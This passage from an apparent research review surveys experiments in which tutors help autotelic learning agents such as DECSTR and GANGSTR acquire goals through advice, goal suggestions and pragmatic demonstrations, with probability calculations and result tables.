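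The most substantial development since then comes from Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*. Cédric Colas is an author of both earlier proposals, and this model implements the checklist item of inferring why something was said. The agent learns unfamiliar video games from its own play and from one message of advice by an earlier player. It considers many possible sets of rules, T, and weighs each by

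P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) · P(L | T) · P(T)

where E is what the agent has experienced and L is the message. A language model estimates P(L | T), the probability that somebody who believed the rules T would write that message. Suppose two sets of rules are equally likely so far, and "avoid yellow" is 20 times as probable from a player who believes that yellow kills. After reading it, the agent gives that set a probability of 20/21, or about 95%.

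In tests on ten games, advice helped both the 120 human participants and the simulated players avoid risky moves and make key discoveries sooner. The researchers left out agents that learn to connect language with behaviour over thousands of paired episodes, reasoning that such agents would learn nothing from a single new message. IMAGINE has the same limitation. The new agent uses advice better than IMAGINE does, but it is not autotelic in the same sense, because its overall aim is to win the game it is given. Its advice also comes from a player who has never watched it and so does not adapt to it.

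### What could be tested

Yu and colleagues explain that it is hard to find out which parts of guidance help children because good guidance depends on what the child has just done, so an experimenter can't give every child the same treatment. Simulated agents make this easier, because researchers can copy them. One copy could receive goal suggestions from a tutor who responds to its progress, while another could receive the same suggestions at times unrelated to its own progress. Any difference in learning would come from the timing. The tutor would have to suggest goals, because descriptions of the first copy's behaviour would be false of the second.

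An experiment in Playground could test how agents should interpret a partner's silence. A scripted partner could mention each achievement less often as the agent mastered it. One agent would treat silence as failure, and another would estimate how often the partner still mentions achievements. Comparing their learned reward functions with the simulation's true rewards would show whether the second agent's was more accurate, and how much accuracy it lost when the agent's estimate was wrong.

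The checklist needs a similar test, in which researchers remove one property at a time and measure how much more slowly an agent learns what a tutor wants. Without that test, the checklist only lists differences between agents and children, some of which may not matter. The claim that social interaction is necessary for advanced intelligence is much harder to test, because its defenders could always blame an agent's failure on a missing ingredient.

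## Experiments with tutors that adapt to the learner

Researchers at Sorbonne University and their co-authors have tested several items on the checklist with simulated robot arms that stack blocks. In these experiments, the partner arranges the scene, suggests goals or chooses what to show. The agents judge their own success with rules the researchers wrote, so the results are evidence more about tutors than about learned rewards.

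### Descriptions without a learned reward

Akakzia, Colas and colleagues (2020), in *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation*, gave their agent DECSTR a built-in test of success. DECSTR controls an arm in front of a red, a green and a blue block. A program describes the scene by answering nine yes-or-no questions, three about which pairs of blocks are close together and six about which block is above which. A goal specifies all nine answers, and the agent rewards itself when the scene matches them. Only 35 of the 512 combinations of answers describe arrangements the blocks can physically form, including stacks and pyramids.

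The agent first learns to build these arrangements without any language. It sorts the ones it has already produced into five groups by order of discovery, and picks a group with a probability proportional to

(1 − C) · |LP|

where C is its recent success rate and LP is the recent change in that rate. A group with 40% success after a gain of 30 points has a weight of 0.18. A group with 95% success after a gain of 2 points has a weight of 0.001, so the agent almost stops practising it. The partner helps by setting up the scene, as IMAGINE's simulation does. After an initial period, 21% of episodes start with a stack of two blocks, 9% with a stack of three, and half with a block already in the gripper. Agents without this help did significantly worse.

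A scripted partner then describes one change in each of 5,000 episodes, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". A network trained on these examples proposes final arrangements that fit a given sentence and starting arrangement. For "put red close to green", it might propose the two blocks side by side or a pyramid that includes them. The agent pursues one proposal and can switch to another if that one fails.

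Between 93% and 99% of the arrangements the network proposed fitted the sentence. In 100 tries, it also found at least 90% of the arrangements that would fit, although its training data contained only about a fifth of them. It did equally well on sentences missing from its training data, but this was an easy test. For example, the missing sentence "put green on top of red" means the same as "put green above red", which was in the training data. DECSTR carried out 89% of instructions at the first attempt and 99% within five.

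For comparison, Akakzia and colleagues trained an agent that resembled IMAGINE, whose policy took the sentence directly as input and whose reward function was perfect. It succeeded 76% of the time and never learned to stack. The paper reports 14,000 training episodes for this agent, whereas DECSTR needed about 1.2 million to master 95% of its goals. Unless the two figures count episodes differently, the comparison is very uneven. Both agents received correct rewards, so the result doesn't show how DECSTR would compare with an agent that had learned its reward.

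Built-in facts make the agent less sensitive to the partner's mistakes. If the partner leaves something out, DECSTR loses a training example but doesn't wrongly record the goal as not achieved. If the partner says "get red above green" when red is above blue, DECSTR may later build the wrong stack for that sentence, but it can still build every stack. Retraining the network that proposes arrangements takes about two minutes. In IMAGINE, the same mistake would affect the reward function and then the policy trained on it.

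A drawback of DECSTR is that someone has to choose the relations between blocks that define its goals. Akakzia and colleagues argue that this takes less knowledge than writing a reward for each goal. The goal counts support this argument, since two relations produce 35 goals with three blocks and about 70,000 with five. But no description can teach DECSTR a goal that those relations can't express, such as putting a block in a drawer.

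### A goal at the edge and one just beyond

In *Help Me Explore*, a tutor suggests goals to an agent called GANGSTR while the agent is still learning to manipulate five blocks. Every episode starts with all the blocks on the table, and without a tutor the agent never discovers stacks of four or five.

The tutor has a map of the possible arrangements, in which two are neighbours if moving one block turns the first into the second. It also keeps a list of the arrangements that the learner has produced. A tutored episode works as follows:

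1. The tutor names an arrangement that the learner has produced before and that has a neighbour it has never produced.
2. If the learner succeeds, the tutor names that neighbour as the next goal.
3. If the learner fails at the second goal, it stores the pair and practises it later on its own.

A tutor might ask a learner that has stacked three blocks but never four to build a stack of three and then a stack of four. The learner starts the second task with three blocks already stacked, so it needs only one lucky placement to succeed.

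The researchers varied the share of tutored episodes from 0% to 100%, with five runs per setting, and tested the agents on 11 kinds of arrangement. All the tutored agents beat the untutored one by more than 30%. With 0.1% of episodes tutored, the learner began to master arrangements that it never mastered alone. With 0.2%, or about 24 of the 12,000 episodes in each training epoch, it eventually mastered all 11 kinds. Agents learned fastest with a moderate share. Those with 5% or 20% learned faster than the agent with 100%, but the paper doesn't claim that they reached higher final success.

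These percentages understate the tutor's influence, because GANGSTR spends half of its untutored episodes practising the pairs it has stored. With 20% of episodes tutored, up to 60% of all episodes can therefore go to goals that the tutor chose (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5). With 0.2% tutored, the figure is still about 50%. Without this practice, the agent with 0.2% of episodes tutored struggled, while the one with 20% still mastered the goals but took longer.

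Choosing goals by learning progress did not replace the tutor. An agent that chose this way did better than one that chose at random, partly because the researchers had sorted its goals into the 11 test categories, but it still didn't master all 11. It could choose only among arrangements it had already produced. The agent that Gaven and colleagues trained didn't have this limit because its designers gave it the full list of goals.

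GANGSTR's planning also contributes to the result. The agent records how often it succeeds at each step between arrangements and splits a distant goal into a chain of these steps. Without this planning, the agent tutored in 0.2% of episodes did more than 45% worse. A tutor that names the next small step may help much less if the learner can't link the steps.

*Teaching Predicate-based Autotelic Agents* (Akakzia, 2022) describes a later version of the method in which the learner asks for help when it estimates that it isn't progressing enough alone, so the tutor no longer has to decide when to step in.

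### Tutors that avoid ambiguity

A tutor can also help by choosing examples that have only one plausible meaning. Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022), in *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, tried this with a box of coloured balls. Drawing pink and then orange achieves goal 1, while drawing orange and then pink achieves both goal 1 and goal 2, so a learner that sees the second sequence can't tell which goal the tutor meant. The researchers gave one tutor an extra reward when it could recognise the goal from its own draws, and that tutor learned to demonstrate goal 1 with pink and then orange.

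Instructions can be ambiguous in the same way. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Overcoming Referential Ambiguity in Language-Guided Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, used a plain red block, a plain blue block and a striped blue block. Each goal is to bring two of them together, and the tutor may mention only one feature of each block. "Put blue next to red" could therefore refer to either blue block. The learner infers the goal with Bayes' rule:

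P(goal | instruction) ∝ P(instruction | goal) · P(goal)

Suppose all goals are equally likely and the tutor picks at random among the valid instructions. There are seven for red with plain blue and eight for red with striped blue. The probability that the tutor means the plain blue block is then

(1/7) / (1/7 + 1/8) = 8/15

or about 53%, hardly better than a coin toss. A more careful tutor uses only instructions that fit a single goal. "Put red next to striped" leaves no doubt, even for a learner that knows nothing about the tutor's habits.

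The learner can also help by rephrasing its guess, which the tutor accepts or rejects. A "literal" learner doesn't change its interpretation of words after a rejection. A "pragmatic" learner subtracts 0.1 from the probability of using that wording for that goal and rescales the rest. If it says "put red next to blue", meaning the plain blue block, and the tutor rejects this, that probability falls from 1/7 to about 0.05. The next time it hears those words, it assigns a 72% probability to the striped block.

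A single rejection changes the learner a lot, and the tutor sometimes rejects a correct guess because it has misunderstood the rephrasing. Even so, pragmatic learners misunderstood less often over time, while literal learners kept misunderstanding at the same rate. When a pragmatic learner was paired with a careful tutor, the misunderstandings eventually stopped. Pragmatic learners also adapted to tutors that preferred to mention colour or texture. However, the experiment had only three goals, and a learner with thousands of goals would receive far fewer corrections for each.

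### Clearer demonstrations

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) reports the largest test of these ideas, in which tutors demonstrated to learners how to build DECSTR's 35 arrangements.

Suppose the green and red blocks are together, the blue one is further away, and the goal is to put blue close to red. An ordinary tutor pushes the blue block to the red one, which looks the same as bringing all three together. A careful tutor moves the red block to the blue one, away from green. The researchers tested both tutors in 500 situations with two easily confused goals. The ordinary tutor's demonstrations of the two goals had the same outcome 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the careful tutor.

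The tutor becomes careful by training on all the goals beforehand and earning an extra reward whenever it can infer its goal from its own movements. It infers the goal by calculating how likely its policy would be to produce those movements under each goal. The pragmatic learner earns the same kind of reward on its own attempts. The table shows how often learners recognised the demonstrated goal and how often they could reach a goal themselves.

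| Tutor and learner | Recognised, 100 demonstrations per goal | Reached, 100 per goal | Recognised, 1,000 per goal | Reached, 1,000 per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, literal | 30.9% | 50.2% | 75.3% | 93.3% |
| Careful, literal | 49.6% | 62.7% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| Ordinary, pragmatic | 61.3% | 84.8% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
| Careful, pragmatic | 69.2% | 89.4% | 84.7% | 97.1% |

With 100 demonstrations per goal, improving only the learner raised success by 35 points, while improving only the tutor raised it by 13. This is encouraging for agents that people will teach, because a designer can change the agent but not the person teaching it. With 1,000 demonstrations per goal, the differences in success almost disappeared. However, even 100 per goal adds up to 3,500 demonstrations, and with 10 per goal no tutor-learner pair mastered every goal.

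Caselles-Dupré and colleagues acknowledge that their tutor has no model of the learner. It chooses demonstrations that it would understand itself, which works well when tutor and learner have the same body and similar networks. A demonstration that seems obvious to a person could be unclear to a robot. The learner also always pursues the goal it thinks the tutor has shown, so it has less freedom than GANGSTR to choose its own goals.

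### What descriptions cost the teacher

In their study of learning from descriptions, Nguyen and colleagues also counted how many responses from a simulated teacher their agents needed to reach 30% success at following directions through a building and 85% success at editing words on request. They measured success on requests kept out of training.

| Task | Teacher's response | Responses needed | Final success on test requests |
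|---|---|---|---|
| Directions | Demonstration | 45,000 | 32.0% |
| Directions | Description | 406,000 | 31.9% |
| Directions | Reward (better of two kinds) | target not reached | 20.5% |
| Editing | Demonstration | 118,000 | 93.0% |
| Editing | Description | 573,000 | 89.0% |
| Editing | Reward (both kinds) | target not reached | 0% |

Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether demonstrations or descriptions take less effort overall, since this depends on the teacher. Someone who can't program would struggle to demonstrate the editing task, which requires regular expressions, a code for patterns in text. Based on the counts, descriptions save time only if each takes less than about a ninth as long as a demonstration in the first task, or a fifth in the second. At a minute each, 406,000 descriptions would take nearly 6,800 hours, so one person couldn't realistically teach this agent from scratch.

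The simulated teacher also chooses its words with some care. It drafts several descriptions of the agent's route and keeps those that would lead a trained route-follower along a similar path. In the editing task, it looks at several words before describing a change. If the agent has turned "embolden" into "emboldec", both "replace all n with c" and "replace the last letter with c" are true, but only the first matches the rule the agent used. If the agent also turned "now" into "cow", the teacher can rule out the second. A true description can therefore still mislead an agent if it doesn't fit what the agent did.

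When the agent comes close to the requested route, the teacher uses a request that a person wrote for that route. The teacher therefore has to know the right answer, which a real observer might not. The agent also needed a second policy, trained on unlabelled examples, to produce sensible behaviour at first. Without that policy, success was 0% on directions and 0.2% on editing. An autotelic agent that is still learning to move has no such policy, and its early behaviour may give a partner little to describe.

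### When the tutor doesn't know every goal

The tutor in *Help Me Explore* has much more information than a person would. A program built the tutor's map by moving blocks around a grid, and the tutor has a complete record of the learner's discoveries. It sends each goal as a list of facts that the learner can use immediately. A person would have to remember which of about 70,000 arrangements the learner had produced, then put the next goal into words.

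If the tutor forgets that the learner has mastered a goal, it would waste an episode or two. Suggesting an impossible goal could do more damage, because GANGSTR stores the pairs it fails at and practises them later. It spends half of its own episodes on this rehearsal, and a few impossible suggestions could take up much of that time. Researchers could test this by adding arrangements that the blocks can't form to the tutor's map and measuring how many the learner can receive before its performance drops.

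Language models could do some of the tutor's work. In SIMA 2, a Gemini model set the tasks that the agent practised. In *Autotelic LLM-Based Exploration for Goal-Conditioned RL*, a language model considers how difficult and learnable goals are and writes each new goal as a reward function in code. The agent then chooses among these goals based on its learning progress. Coding the rewards avoids training a classifier, but the code can check only the information it has access to. An error in the code will also recur every time the agent pursues that goal.

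Tutoring research also includes learners that don't act in a world. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) pairs a teacher model with a small student language model in a study of conversation. A research plan in *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024) is closer to the block-stacking work. It proposes to study what motivates people to interact with tutors and how agents can come to understand a tutor's guidance. It hypothesizes that learners need to develop a discrete representation of their tasks to communicate efficiently with a tutor. DECSTR and GANGSTR have such a representation from the start, so their results can't show how hard it would be to learn.

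If the learner's reward came from descriptions, its classifier would have few or no examples of success for goals just beyond the learner's abilities. If the tutor only named such a goal, the learner might achieve it without recognising that it had. The tutor should therefore also describe the outcome, which would give the classifier a correct example. Playground would suit an experiment comparing a tutor that only suggests goals, one that only describes results, and one that does both.
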